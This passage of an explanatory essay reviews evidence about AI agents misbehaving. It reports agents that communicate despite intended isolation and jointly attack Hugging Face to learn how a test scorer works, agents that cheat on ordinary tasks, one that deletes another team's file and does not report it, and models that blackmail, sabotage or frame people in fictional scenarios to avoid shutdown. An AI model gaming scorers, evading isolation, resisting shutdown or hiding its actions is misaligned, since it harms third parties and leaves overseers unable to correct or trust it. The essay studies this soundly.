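The largest incident so far happened the same month, when agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face. Mowshowitz discussed the case on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 then joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the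 answers. Many had tasks that an unintended flaw had made impossible. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

OpenAI had given these agents one goal, to pass the test. They adopted a second, to understand the scorer, because it would help them pass. Instrumental convergence predicts this pattern. The agents' attack on a real company comes fairly close to the devious behaviour that Andreessen told Thompson would change his mind, though it falls far short of hiring a hitman.

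It does not show that AI wants to kill anyone. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and METR reports no sign that they meant to injure people. They were also taking a hacking test, so breaking into computers was close to what people had asked them to do. METR judged their motives from a huge body of records, much of which its investigators had to hand to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

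Agents cheat on ordinary tasks as well as in hacking exercises. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, with a test that measures how often 20 models cheat on such tasks, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The agent could do this without any ill will towards the other team, because that team's work did not count towards its task.

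A model that cheats in most runs is not simply doing what its owners tell it. But newer models generally cheat less than older ones from the same company, which is evidence against the idea that every capable planner is bound to cheat. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. These estimates are rough, and the true figure for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Arghal and colleagues also warn that a system with bad goals might behave well whenever that served its goals, so a low score is only limited reassurance. Still, the spread in rates suggests that much depends on how developers train their models, which fits Andreessen's preference for ordinary engineering practice.

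### How far training changes it

Anthropic researchers found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In a later Anthropic paper, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behavior out of older Claude models. Across three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 gave in an average of 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

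They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

The cause they propose complicates both sides' arguments. They considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded such conduct, but now think that the safety training of the time, which was mostly chat, had not covered agents with tools. On this account, the model lacked guidance, so it treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories do. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This explanation supports what Andreessen said in 2026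 about models acting out the doomers' own writing. It also means that the blackmail may come less from a calculation like 0.9 against 0.63 than from a familiar plot, as the commenter who cited porby might have expected, though the harm to the person blackmailed is the same.

Better conduct on a test does not always mean better conduct elsewhere. Training on scenarios that resembled the test improved the score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to prevent it. After reporting progress in reducing blackmail, Anthropic published further case studies from simulated workplaces, in which agents altered records, hid a change to a program or mislabelled a transcript.

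The earlier Anthropic tests also included a fictional scenario involving murder, and some models took harmful actions there too. This is the closest the evidence comes to contradicting Andreessen's claim that AI will not try to kill anyone. It is weak evidence, because nobody was in danger and the models may have been role-playing, but he can no longer say that such behaviour is impossible for a machine that is not alive.
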